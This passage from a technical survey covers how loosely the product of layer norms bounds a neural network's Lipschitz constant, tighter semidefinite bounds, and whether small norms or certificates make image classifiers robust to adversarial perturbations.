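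An activation function can partly realign these directions by switching neurons off. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) calculate how much this can help in an idealised case, where each layer stretches one random direction far more than all the others. The alignment of two vectors of length 1 is the sum of the products of their entries. For random vectors with many entries, about half the products are positive and half are negative, so they nearly cancel. If the activation switches off exactly the neurons with negative products, the remaining sum approaches 1/π, or about 0.32. Even the best pattern of active neurons therefore keeps less than a third of the product bound at each activation layer. A network with five linear layers has four activation layers between them, so the bound is about π⁴ ≈ 97 times too large. Trained layers are not random and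 usually stretch several directions strongly, so Scaman and Virmaux expect smaller errors from this cause in practice.

Inactive neurons can make the error infinite. Kuang and colleagues give an example with two neurons:

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y).

In the two-layer network y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y), multiplying the layer norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 10⁶. But y is never negative, so −1000y is never positive, z is always 0, and the true Lipschitz constant is 0.

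The inactive neuron here is easy to spot, but a small change makes this much harder. Let z = 10⁶ · ReLU(1 − ReLU(y)), where y is now the output of many earlier layers. z changes only while y is between 0 and 1. If y is above 1 for every input, z is always 0 and the huge weight has no effect, but if y passes through the range from 0 to 1, the weight multiplies the network's sensitivity by a million. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which values y can take, and the earlier layers' norms do not provide this information.

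Biases are another cause, since they affect the true constant but not the product. Take 100 ReLU neurons that all receive the same number x with a weight of 1. The output adds half of them and subtracts the other half. Both weight matrices have a spectral norm of √100 = 10, so the bound is 100 whatever the biases are. If all the biases are equal, the neurons cancel and the true constant is 0. If the added neurons have a bias of −1 and the subtracted ones a bias of 1, each of the 50 pairs contributes a slope of −1 between x = −1 and x = 1, and the true constant is 50. Kuang and colleagues prove that the error from this cause can grow in proportion to the number of neurons in a layer, and errors in successive layers multiply.

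Finally, rescaling the weights can change the bound even when it doesn't change the network's function. Because ReLU(αx) = α · ReLU(x) for any positive α, dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by α and multiplying its outgoing weights by α leaves the function unchanged. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), with the identity for both weight matrices. Its bound is 1, which is exact. Dividing the first neuron's incoming weight by 1,000 leaves the first matrix with a norm of 1, because the second neuron still has a weight of 1. Multiplying the first neuron's outgoing weight by 1,000 raises the norm of the second matrix to 1,000. The bound is then 1,000, although the function's Lipschitz constant is still 1.

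A program can also search for the rescaling with the smallest product, which is still a valid bound on the original network's Lipschitz constant. This bound may not be exact. For example, the usual two-neuron network for the absolute value, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the product is at least 2 under any rescaling.

### How loose the bound is in larger networks

Measuring the error requires knowing the true Lipschitz constant. Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with only two inputs so that they could search a fine grid of input points for the steepest slope. The networks had 20 neurons per layer and learned to reproduce a randomly generated smooth function.

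| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip bound | Steepest slope on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The product bound was about 5 times too large with four layers and more than 1,100 times too large with ten, although the networks became only slightly steeper as depth increased.

Scaman and Virmaux's own bound, SeqLip, accounts for alignment. For each pair of neighbouring layers, it finds the pattern of active neurons that best aligns their directions, then multiplies the results. With ten layers, this makes the bound about eight times smaller, but still 144 times too large, so misalignment between neighbours explains only part of the error. The rest likely arises because SeqLip allows patterns of active neurons that no input produces and chooses the pattern for each pair of layers separately.

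A grid search is impossible for image classifiers, which have thousands of inputs. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, Scaman and Virmaux computed a product bound of 3.62 × 10⁷ and a SeqLip bound of about 5.45 × 10⁶. With the product bound, a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 2 × 10⁻⁷. Scaman and Virmaux could not determine how much of the bound was error and how much reflected the network's real sensitivity. Kuang and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which the product was too large by factors from about 10² to more than 10²⁰.

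Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, bound the Lipschitz constant from above by the product of the layer norms and from below by the largest Jacobian norm among the training points they examined. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network trained on the ImageNet photographs, the two bounds differ by about 40 orders of magnitude. The product was already around 10²⁷ before training, which they attribute to its exponential growth with depth.

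The product overstates the true constant by at most forty orders of magnitude, and the error could be smaller because the true constant may be well above the lower bound. Khromov and Singh argue that it is not well above the lower bound, at least near the data. On the smaller ResNet-18, they took the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms, computed the norms at a million mixtures of them, and found that the norms rose by less than a factor of two. They also trained a classifier with two inputs and sampled a million points across its input square. The lower bound from the training points was 135.8, the steepest sampled slope was 144.2 and the product was 389.1. The slope was steepest near the decision boundaries, which ran close to training points.

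In the two-input example, the samples cover every region where the network could be steep, so the product really is about 2.7 times too large. The evidence for ImageNet is weaker because each image has 150,528 numbers, and mixtures of 1,000 images cover very little of that space. Khromov and Singh therefore describe their lower bound as an estimate of an "effective" constant, which applies only to the data and its surroundings. This estimate cannot support a certificate, because sampling can miss a narrow steep region that a perturbation could reach.

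### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

Near an input, a ReLU network acts as a matrix that depends only on which neurons are active there. The network's global Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of these matrices over all patterns of active neurons that some input produces. A network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns.

Scaman and Virmaux prove that finding the largest norm is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. Their proof uses networks that simply add up their hidden neurons:

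f(x) = ReLU(w₁·x) + ReLU(w₂·x) + … + ReLU(wₙ·x).

The gradient of f at x is the sum of the weight vectors w of the neurons that are active at x. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, then for any set of neurons, some x activates exactly that set. So the Lipschitz constant of f is the length of the longest vector that is a sum of some of the w's. With 50 neurons, there are about 10¹⁵ possible sums. Finding the longest one is a form of a known NP-hard problem, maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve all such problems in time polynomial in n.

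The result concerns the hardest cases and does not rule out good upper bounds. A practical method can search for a provable upper bound on the constant that is smaller than the product of the layer norms.

### Tighter bounds from semidefinite programming

The product bound uses only the fact that the activation function's output changes by no more than its input. With ReLU and many other activation functions, the output also never falls when the input rises. LipSDP, the method introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), uses both facts.

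The function ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) shows how. Its weight matrices have norms √13 and √2, so the product bound is √26 ≈ 5.10. Suppose x changes by h, and let p and q be the resulting changes in the two neurons' outputs. Since p is somewhere between 0 and 3h, the expression p(3h − p) cannot be negative. Similarly, q(2h − q) cannot be negative. Now

9h² − (p − q)² = 2·p(3h − p) + 3·q(2h − q) + (3h − p − q)² + q²,

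as one can check by multiplying out both sides. Nothing on the right can be negative, so (p − q)² is at most 9h². The output changes by at most three times as much as x, and the bound falls from 5.10 to 3.

LipSDP has to find the multipliers, which are 2 and 3 in this identity. Its more precise version gives each neuron its own multiplier and searches for the values that prove the smallest bound. A proof is valid if a certain matrix built from the weights and multipliers has no negative eigenvalues. This makes the search a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem that efficient general algorithms can solve. Separate multipliers also make the bound independent of how the ReLU neurons are scaled. A faster version uses one multiplier per layer, so its bound depends on the scaling.

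The true constant of the example is smaller still, at 1, because ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. LipSDP can't reach this value because biases cancel out of the changes h, p and q, so its bound must hold for every choice of biases. With a different bias, the function becomes ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x − 2), which has a slope of 3 between x = 0 and x = 1. For the same reason, no semidefinite bound of this kind can go below 50 for the earlier network of 100 neurons, even when the biases make its output constant. Methods that bound the local Lipschitz constant can use the biases, because they track which neurons can be active within a limited region.

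The matrix in LipSDP covers all the layers at once, so the computation becomes slow for large networks. *ECLipsE* (2024) presents a method that works through the layers one at a time. After each layer, it constructs a new way of measuring distance, chosen so that the layer cannot increase the distance between two inputs. In the example, one suitable squared distance after the hidden layer is

((p − q)² + q²) / 9,

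which is at most h² by the identity above. The output p − q has a square of at most nine times this quantity, which gives the bound of 3 again. The product bound measures the same hidden change by p² + q². It then has to allow for the worst combination of p and q, even though no input produces a change that is the worst for both layers. Choosing the multipliers one layer at a time can't give a smaller bound than choosing them all together, but it takes less time.

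Kuang and colleagues compared these approaches on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, which classified at least 97% of the MNIST test digits correctly.

| Bound | Value | Time to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the spectral norms | 26.78 | not stated |
| Product after the best rescaling found | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

Kuang and colleagues expected LipSDP to take several times longer than ECLipsE. Rescaling the neurons achieved 54% of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time. They report that after training with an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight, the two methods give almost the same bound. Much of the apparent advantage of semidefinite methods in such networks therefore comes from correcting a poor choice of scale. The experiment does not show how close 17.88 is to the true constant.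 The network also had only three weight matrices, so the product of their norms was unlikely to overstate the constant by much.

### Training against the bound

A tighter estimate helps little when the network's true Lipschitz constant is large. Leino and colleagues trained a standard CIFAR-10 network whose product bound was 1.2 × 10⁷. A search for steep regions found two inputs where the difference between two class scores changed by about 1,100 times the distance between the inputs. Even with an exact global constant, certifying their usual radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, would therefore require a margin of at least 155. Training has to make the network less steep before a global constant can give useful certificates. Doing this by lowering the product bound may also make the bound more accurate.

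Kuang and colleagues prove this for a deep linear network, which has no activation functions and only multiplies its input by one matrix after another. They require the matrices W₁, …, W_L to multiply to the identity, so the network returns its input and has a true constant of 1. Let K be the product of the spectral norms. The following three statements are then equivalent:

1. K equals 1, so the bound is exact.
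2. The matrices have the smallest K possible for a network that computes the identity.
3. Every matrix has a condition number of 1, meaning that it stretches all directions equally.

K is at least 1, because it is an upper bound on a constant of 1. Orthogonal matrices give K = 1, so statements 1 and 2 are equivalent. The layers before the last multiply to W_L⁻¹, so K is at least ‖W_L‖ · ‖W_L⁻¹‖, the condition number of W_L. If K is 1, this condition number is also 1, and the same reasoning applies to the remaining layers in turn. Conversely, matrices that stretch all directions equally are multiples of orthogonal matrices, so the product of their norms equals the norm of their product, which is 1.

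For example, let the first layer multiply the first coordinate by 10 and the second layer divide it by 10, while both leave the second coordinate alone. The network computes the identity, which has Lipschitz constant 1, but K, the product of the layer norms, is 10. Training with a penalty on K can shrink the 10 towards 1 and raise the 1/10 to match, without changing what the network computes. Kuang and colleagues argue that the weights of large nonlinear networks can be adjusted in a similar way, because many settings give nearly the same function. They use this to motivate penalising the product, but do not prove it for networks with activation functions.

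Leino and colleagues included the product bound in the training loss of their GloRo networks, which provide evidence that the bound works in practice. After training, they searched for the steepest change in score difference, starting from 100 random pairs of test images and moving both images in each pair for 7,500 optimisation steps. The steepest change they found is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant.

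| Dataset and training | Product bound | Largest ratio found | Bound divided by ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 54,000 | 140 | 390 |
| MNIST, GloRo | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 12,000,000 | 1,100 | 11,000 |
| CIFAR-10, GloRo | 15.8 | 11.0 | 1.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, standard | 22,000,000 | 360 | 61,000 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, GloRo | 12.5 | 5.9 | 2.1 |

The last column matters most because it does not depend on the scale of the network's scores. On CIFAR-10, the product bound overstates the Lipschitz constant by a factor of at most 1.4 for the GloRo network, and possibly by as much as 11,000 for the standard network.

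The remaining gaps may be smaller than they appear. Leino and colleagues note that their search becomes harder as the number of inputs grows, so part of the gap on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, may come from steep regions that the search missed. They also used fewer power iterations when training on the larger datasets and suggest that more would tighten the bounds. On CIFAR-10, replacing the estimate of 15.8 with 11.0 would raise certified robust accuracy from 58% to 64%. The true constant is at least 11.0, so a perfect estimate could add at most those six percentage points.

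The networks in the table use MinMax activations, which sort their inputs in pairs, instead of ReLU. But this choice cannot explain the whole improvement, because a GloRo network with ReLU had a product bound of 3.2 on MNIST, and the search found a ratio of 3.0.

A tight global bound can still be well above the slopes near the data. The largest local ratios that Leino and colleagues found around the CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.7, less than a quarter of the global bound.

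A tight bound is of little use if a network has to fit the data badly to achieve it. Kuang and colleagues tested this by training MNIST classifiers under ten different limits on the Lipschitz constant, from 10 to 100. They compared a penalty on the product bound with AOL, CPL, SLL and Sandwich layers, which meet the limit by construction and satisfy the LipSDP condition for any parameter values. The penalty is μ · K, where K is the product bound. Every 200 steps, they multiply μ by the ratio of K to the limit, so μ grows while K is above the limit and shrinks while K is below it.

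They applied this penalty to an ordinary ReLU network and to one with a new activation function designed to avoid the causes of looseness. This function, called the quadrature nonlinearity, replaces each number x with the pair (cos x, sin x). As x changes, the pair moves around a circle at a constant speed, so a neuron can never become inactive. The network also needs no biases in its hidden layers, because

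sin(x + b) = sin b · cos x + cos b · sin x.

Changing the two weights on the right has the same effect as changing b. The neurons sin x and sin(x + π) always sum to 0, but with biases their product bound is 2. When the sum is written in terms of cos x and sin x, the combined weights are both 0, so the bound is also 0. Each neuron also has a trainable scale that does not affect the bound, so training can do the rescaling.

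The table shows the average training loss, measured near the end of training, at four of the ten limits.

| Limit | Sandwich | CPL | ReLU with penalty | Quadrature with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 27.8 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 59.9 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

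The quadrature network had the lowest loss at the seven highest limits, and CPL had the lowest at the other three. The ReLU network shows the effect of the penalty alone. Its loss was more than seven times that of the Sandwich network at a limit of 10, but slightly lower at limits of 59.9 and above. So penalising the product is enough to match a semidefinite method when the limit is high. When the limit is low, the looseness that remains after training raises the ReLU network's loss, and changing the activation function removes most of the difference.

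These are differences between very small losses. Accuracy on the test digits was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every limit. A lower loss under the same limit suggests larger margins and therefore larger certified radii, but Kuang and colleagues did not report certified or empirical robust accuracy. Their networks were small, with hidden layers of 100 neurons, and they left MinMax out of this comparison because it took too long to run.

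## Whether small layer norms alone make a network robust

Many methods lower the norms of a network's layers in the belief that large norms make it fragile. Liang and Huang (2021), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, split the reasoning behind this belief into steps:

1. Large layer norms give the network a large global Lipschitz constant.
2. A large global constant means large local constants around the data.
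3. Large local constants let a small perturbation change the scores enough to change the prediction.

They argue that layer norms can be large even when the global constant is small, and that the global constant can be large even when the network is steep only far from the data. Norm penalties rely on the reverse argument, that small norms imply a small global constant, which in turn implies stable predictions. That argument can fail in other ways.

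### Robust networks with large norms

Liang and Huang prove that all the layer norms can be arbitrarily large while the network's Lipschitz constant is 0. In their example, each of two consecutive layers sets to 0 the coordinates that the other keeps, so the output is 0 for every input. Such a network can't classify anything, but the product of the layer norms also overstates the Lipschitz constant of trained networks.

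Their other proof concerns a network that does classify. It assumes that points from different classes are always more than 2ε apart, so the balls of radius ε around them don't overlap. The classifier outputs one number and predicts the class whose label is nearest. A function that equals the correct label throughout each ball is continuous on the balls, so some neural network approximates it to within 0.1. That network has 100% robust accuracy at distance ε.

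Liang and Huang make the network's global Lipschitz constant large by adding a steep rise in its output far from the data. If all the data lie between 0 and 1 in every coordinate, the network can also output about −1.1 where every coordinate is between 2 and 3, and about 0.1 where every coordinate is between u and 4, with u slightly above 3. The output then has to rise by at least 1 between the points (3, …, 3) and (u, …, u). Moving u towards 3 makes this rise arbitrarily steep without changing any prediction near the data.

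Both proofs show that small norms are not necessary for robustness. Neither shows whether lowering the norms helps in practice.

### Fragile networks with small norms

Cisse and colleagues justify Parseval networks with a bound on the average loss under attack. For the usual classification loss and perturbations of Euclidean length up to ε, Cisse and colleagues show that

loss under attack ≤ ordinary loss + √2 · L · ε,

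where L is the network's global Lipschitz constant. Lowering L shrinks the last term but may raise the ordinary loss. For example, halving the weights of all ten layers of a ReLU network, and shrinking the biases to match, divides every score by 1,024 but leaves the network exactly as easy to fool.

Training usually counteracts this shrinkage, because smaller margins raise the classification loss. A limit on the norms can therefore force the network to produce its margins with gentler slopes. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) compared two fully connected CIFAR-10 networks that both classified about 45% of unaltered images correctly. One had a product bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. Under Euclidean attacks on 2,000 test images, the network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as the perturbations grew. It gave the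 correct class a lower average probability on unaltered images, but that probability fell more slowly under attack. The networks were also trained with different optimisers, so the norm limit may not explain the whole difference.

Batch normalisation, a standard component of convolutional networks, lets a norm penalty shrink the preceding layer's weights without affecting the classification loss or the network's sensitivity. During training, it subtracts each feature's average over the current batch of images, divides by the feature's standard deviation and multiplies by a trained number γ. Halving the preceding layer's weights also halves the standard deviation, so the output stays the same.

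After training, the averages and standard deviations are fixed, so batch normalisation multiplies each feature by γ divided by its standard deviation σ and adds a constant. Its norm is the largest value of |γ|/σ, which a penalty on the convolutions doesn't limit. *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* (2024) reports that as the limit on a convolution's norm became stricter, the norm of the batch normalisation after it grew, and the norm of the two together fell only slightly.

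*On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole batch as the input and proves that when a network normalises over the current batch, its Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth, even if its weights are orthogonal. The growth comes from dividing by very small numbers. In the paper's simplified version, which rescales each feature to length 1 over the batch, a feature of length 0.001 gets multiplied by 1,000. The proof constructs two batches that are exponentially close, one confined to fewer dimensions than the other. Normalisation amplifies the dimensions that one batch lacks, layer by layer, until the outputs are far apart. The theorem does not directly cover a finished classifier with fixed averages and standard deviations, but it shows that limits on the weights alone can't bound the constant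 of a network with normalisation layers.

### Parseval networks under attack

Cisse and colleagues tested their method on wide residual networks. They attacked the test images with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel value by the same amount in a single step, in the direction that raises the loss. The columns below give the Euclidean length of the perturbation as a share of the image's length, converted from the signal-to-noise ratios in the original table. Each entry is the percentage of images classified correctly.

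| Dataset and training | Unaltered | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1% | 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 95.63 | 90.16 | 85.97 | 76.62 | 67.21 |
| CIFAR-10, Parseval | 96.28 | 93.03 | 90.40 | 81.76 | 69.10 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 95.49 | 91.17 | 88.90 | 86.75 | 84.87 |
| CIFAR-10, both | 96.08 | 92.51 | 90.05 | 86.89 | 84.53 |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 79.70 | 65.76 | 57.27 | 44.62 | 34.49 |
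| CIFAR-100, Parseval | 80.72 | 72.43 | 66.41 | 55.41 | 41.19 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 79.23 | 67.06 | 62.53 | 56.71 | 51.78 |
| CIFAR-100, both | 80.19 | 73.41 | 67.16 | 58.86 | 39.56 |

Cisse and colleagues call the improvement from Parseval training significant. Liang and Huang consider it slight in most cases. In *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) call it negligible and say that accuracy falls at much the same rate as in a standard network. The improvement depends on the size of the perturbation. At 1%, Parseval training adds about 5 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11 on CIFAR-100, which is more than negligible. At 2.2% on CIFAR-10, it adds only 2 points, while adversarial training adds almost 18. At 2.2% on CIFAR-100, adding Parseval training to adversarial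 training lowers accuracy by 12 points.

Orthogonal weights alone were not enough to make the network robust. When Cisse and colleagues used them but kept ordinary sums in the residual layers instead of Parseval's weighted averages, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 2.2% perturbations was 61.38%, below the standard network's 67.21%. With ordinary sums, small weight norms do not keep the product bound small.

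The attack was also weak by later standards. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, and tested it on 49 published models with deterministic defences. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one model, and by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. A stronger attack might lower all the figures in the table and could change the differences between them. The adversarially trained networks had an advantage in this test because they had trained on single-step perturbations like those in the attack.

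### Lowering the norms directly

Liang and Huang trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with four methods of lowering the layer norms: weight decay, singular value clipping (which lowers singular values above a limit to that limit), and two penalties on the average layer norm, which they call norm decay. One penalty measures lengths by the sum of the absolute entries (the 1-norm), and the other by the maximum norm.

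They attacked the networks with AutoAttack in the maximum norm. Every network had a robust accuracy of about zero at 4/255 and 8/255, so they compared the methods at 1/255, a single brightness step. The table gives each method's robust accuracy, in percent, at its strongest setting in their main comparison.

| Network | No norm control | Weight decay | Clipping at 0.5 | Norm decay, 1-norm | Norm decay, maximum norm |
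|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2 | 56.3 | 48.8 | 56.5 | 56.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0 | 28.2 | 35.2 | 24.5 | 20.0 |
| SENet-18 | 35.7 | 23.5 | 30.5 | 33.6 | 28.6 |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8 | 23.7 | 27.7 | 29.2 | 23.2 |

All sixteen results are below those of the networks without norm control. Across all 64 combinations of network, method and strength, which include milder settings, accuracy on unaltered images rose in 43 but robust accuracy in only 22. Liang and Huang conclude that lowering the norms improves generalisation and can slightly hurt robustness. They suggest that limiting the norms leaves the network less freedom to become flat around the data.

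The evidence that small layer norms do harm is weaker than the evidence that they do not reliably help. The table gives one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated runs, and stronger settings had mixed effects. In Liang and Huang's appendix, ResNet-18 reached its highest robust accuracy, 44.1%, with singular values clipped at 0.1. SENet-18 reached its highest, 42.3%, under a penalty that reduced its accuracy on unaltered images to 78.0%.

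Batch normalisation probably explains much of the inconsistency. Liang and Huang saw its norms grow sharply in some runs and suspected that it was compensating for the smaller weights. They then capped its norms at 5 while using norm decay. The ResNet-18 networks that still learned to classify had robust accuracies between 27.8% and 39.6%, so the cap brought no clear gain. But a cap of 5 is loose, because ResNet-18 has seventeen normalised convolutions in a row and 5¹⁷ is about 8 × 10¹¹.

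*Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* reports results for a ResNet-18 with all batch normalisation removed. The network halves the sum in each residual layer, and the norms of its convolutional and fully connected layers are clipped to 1. The last two columns give the accuracy in percent under two iterative attacks, projected gradient descent and Carlini–Wagner.

| CIFAR-10 network | Unaltered | Projected gradient descent | Carlini–Wagner |
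|---|---|---|---|
| Not clipped, with batch normalisation | 94.77 | 22.15 | 13.85 |
| Clipped, with batch normalisation | 95.28 | 24.48 | 24.31 |
| Clipped, without batch normalisation | 92.08 | 41.37 | 56.28 |

Clipping alone added about 2 points against projected gradient descent, and also removing batch normalisation added another 17. The comparison doesn't include an unclipped network without batch normalisation, so some of the gain may come from removing batch normalisation alone.

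*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) tested Yoshida and Miyato's spectral-norm penalty on CIFAR-10 networks with batch normalisation. The penalty's strength was set so that accuracy on unaltered images matched that of an adversarially trained network. The penalty hardly changed the singular values of the Jacobian at test images and improved robustness little, while adversarial training greatly reduced the singular values and made the network much more robust.

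### Layer norms after adversarial training

Liang and Huang also used three kinds of adversarial training to make the same four architectures robust, then computed each layer's norm, with inputs and outputs measured in the maximum norm. The layer norms were similar to or larger than those of ordinarily trained networks, and were especially large in the robust versions of ResNet-18 and SENet-18.

This rules out layer norms as a measure of robustness, but it does not show that the robust networks were steep. With batch normalisation, the size of a convolution's weights is a poor guide to the slope of the whole network. Yang and colleagues measured the slopes around CIFAR-10 test images directly and found them about sixteen times smaller after adversarial training. Adversarial training can evidently flatten a network near the data without lowering its layer norms.

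### A Euclidean constraint under a maximum-norm attack

Liang and Huang's remaining evidence is Li and colleagues' BCOP network, which uses orthogonal convolutions. Under AutoAttack with a maximum-norm limit of 8/255, it classified only 8.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with about 59.5% for the best adversarially trained networks of the time. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 72.2%. Liang and Huang take these results as a sign that such constraints greatly reduce accuracy and add little robustness.

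But Li and colleagues designed the network for much smaller perturbations. Changing all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of

√3072 · 8/255 ≈ 55.4 · 0.0314 ≈ 1.74.

The usual certified radius for this dataset is 36/255, or about 0.14, so the attack could move an image about twelve times that distance. A Euclidean radius of 0.14 covers a change to all the pixel values only if each changes by less than about 0.65/255.

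The hinge loss that Li and colleagues used confirms the mismatch, because it stops falling once the margin reaches a target, here 0.7071. In a 1-Lipschitz network, that margin certifies a radius of 0.7071/√2 = 0.5. Certifying a radius of 1.74 would take a margin of 2.46, which the loss did not reward. The adversarially trained networks in the comparison, by contrast, were trained against maximum-norm attacks.

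At a Euclidean distance of 36/255, the same kind of network had a certified robust accuracy of 58.26% and an accuracy of 64.12% under projected gradient descent. Its true robust accuracy is therefore between those two figures, at most 14 percentage points below its accuracy on unaltered images. The test by Liang and Huang shows that a small Euclidean certificate offers little protection against the standard maximum-norm attack, but not that the constraint fails to protect against the small Euclidean changes it is meant for.

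Liang and Huang's experiments with norm penalties don't test such certificates either. They left out orthogonal networks because these change the architecture, and the networks they trained had no margin target and no bound small enough to certify anything. Lowering the norms did little for robustness in these networks. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* reports AutoAttack results for 1-Lipschitz networks, which do have such a bound. On CIFAR-10, the 1-Lipschitz networks' accuracy under attack exceeded their certified accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points at a radius of 36/255 and up to 21.7 points at a radius of 1.

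The Lipschitz bound doesn't have to be small if the margins are large enough. In a test against maximum-norm attacks on MNIST, *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* set the Lipschitz constant to 1,000 and obtained provable guarantees by training for margins of 100 or 300.

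## What a network with a fixed Lipschitz constant can represent

A useful certificate requires a margin that is large relative to the Lipschitz constant. A network with a fixed constant might fail to achieve this for three reasons. There may be no function under the limit that separates the classes widely enough, in which case the remedy is a looser limit. Such a function may exist but be one that the network's layers cannot represent, in which case the remedy is different layers. Or the layers may be able to represent it but training doesn't find it, in which case the remedy is a different way of training.

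### Whether a suitable function exists

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Lipschitzness*, assume that inputs from two classes are always at least 2r apart. They define the score

f(x) = (d(x, negatives) − d(x, positives)) / 2r,

where d(x, negatives) is the distance from x to the nearest possible input of the negative class. At a positive input, d(x, positives) is 0 and d(x, negatives) is at least 2r, so f is at least 1. At a negative input, f is at most −1 for the same reason. The sign of f therefore classifies every input correctly.

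By the triangle inequality, moving from x to x′ changes each of the two distances by at most ‖x − x′‖. The score therefore changes by at most ‖x − x′‖ / r, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/r. The score's absolute value is at least 1 at every input from either class, so every such input has a certified radius of at least r. If the closest inputs from the two classes are 2r apart, no classifier can guarantee a larger radius for every input, because the balls around those two inputs would overlap.

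For example, suppose the negative class is all numbers up to 0 and the positive class is all numbers from 2 upwards, so r = 1. Then f(x) = x − 1 between the classes, so its slope is 1 there and 1/2 inside either class.

Yang and colleagues state their theorem only for a local Lipschitz constant, with one of the two inputs fixed at the centre of the ball. They considered global constraints "too severe" because earlier globally constrained networks had fitted the data poorly. But their proof relies on the triangle inequality, which holds for every pair of inputs, so it also shows that f has a global constant of at most 1/r. A global limit therefore does not rule out a perfectly accurate and robust classifier when the classes are separated.

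Real image classes appear to be well separated. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, report that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 in Euclidean distance from the nearest image of another class, and that the corresponding distance for MNIST is 4.06. They also prove that a function can score 1 or −1 at each data point and reach 0 at half the separation distance. On CIFAR-10, such a function would certify a radius of 2.29, about sixteen times the usual radius of 36/255.

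These distances are measured only between images in a dataset. A new image may be far from all of them, or closer to one of the wrong class than to any of its own. Huster and colleagues expect their function to generalise poorly, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be hard to find from a limited sample.

### Replacing local certificates with a global one

Local Lipschitz constants are never larger than the global one, so they might seem able to certify more. Leino and colleagues prove that on a fixed, finite set of points they offer no advantage in principle. Suppose the local constants of a two-class network f certify a radius of ε at every point in a set S. Then there is another classifier g that makes the same predictions on S and whose global constant also certifies ε at every point. The construction has three steps:

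1. Points in S with different predictions must be more than 2ε apart. Otherwise their midpoint would be within ε of both, and f would have to give it both predictions.
2. Divide the input space into Voronoi cells, one for each point in S, so that each cell contains the inputs closest to its point. Keep only the walls between cells whose points have different predictions. These walls are the decision boundary of g.
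3. Let the size of g(x) be the distance from x to the nearest of these walls, divided by ε. Make it positive in the cells of positive points and negative in the others.

The global Lipschitz constant of g is at most 1/ε. If two inputs are on the same side of the boundary, their distances to it differ by at most the distance between them. If they are on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses the boundary, so their distances to it add up to at most the distance between them.

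Every point in S is also more than ε from the boundary. An input on a wall between two cells is equally far from the two points in S that the wall separates, and no other point in S is closer. Those two points are more than 2ε apart, so the input is more than ε from both. Therefore |g| is greater than 1 at every point in S, which certifies a radius of more than ε.

The proof uses the local constants only to show that predictions are stable within ε, so the same construction would match any other certification method on the set S. But g agrees with f only on S. It gives every other input the label of the nearest point in S, and these labels may be much less accurate than f's on new images. To match a network's certificates on a test set, one would have to build g from the test images. Leino and colleagues add that training may not find such a function, and that a layerwise product bound may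 be too loose to certify it.

### Steep targets and rescaled scores

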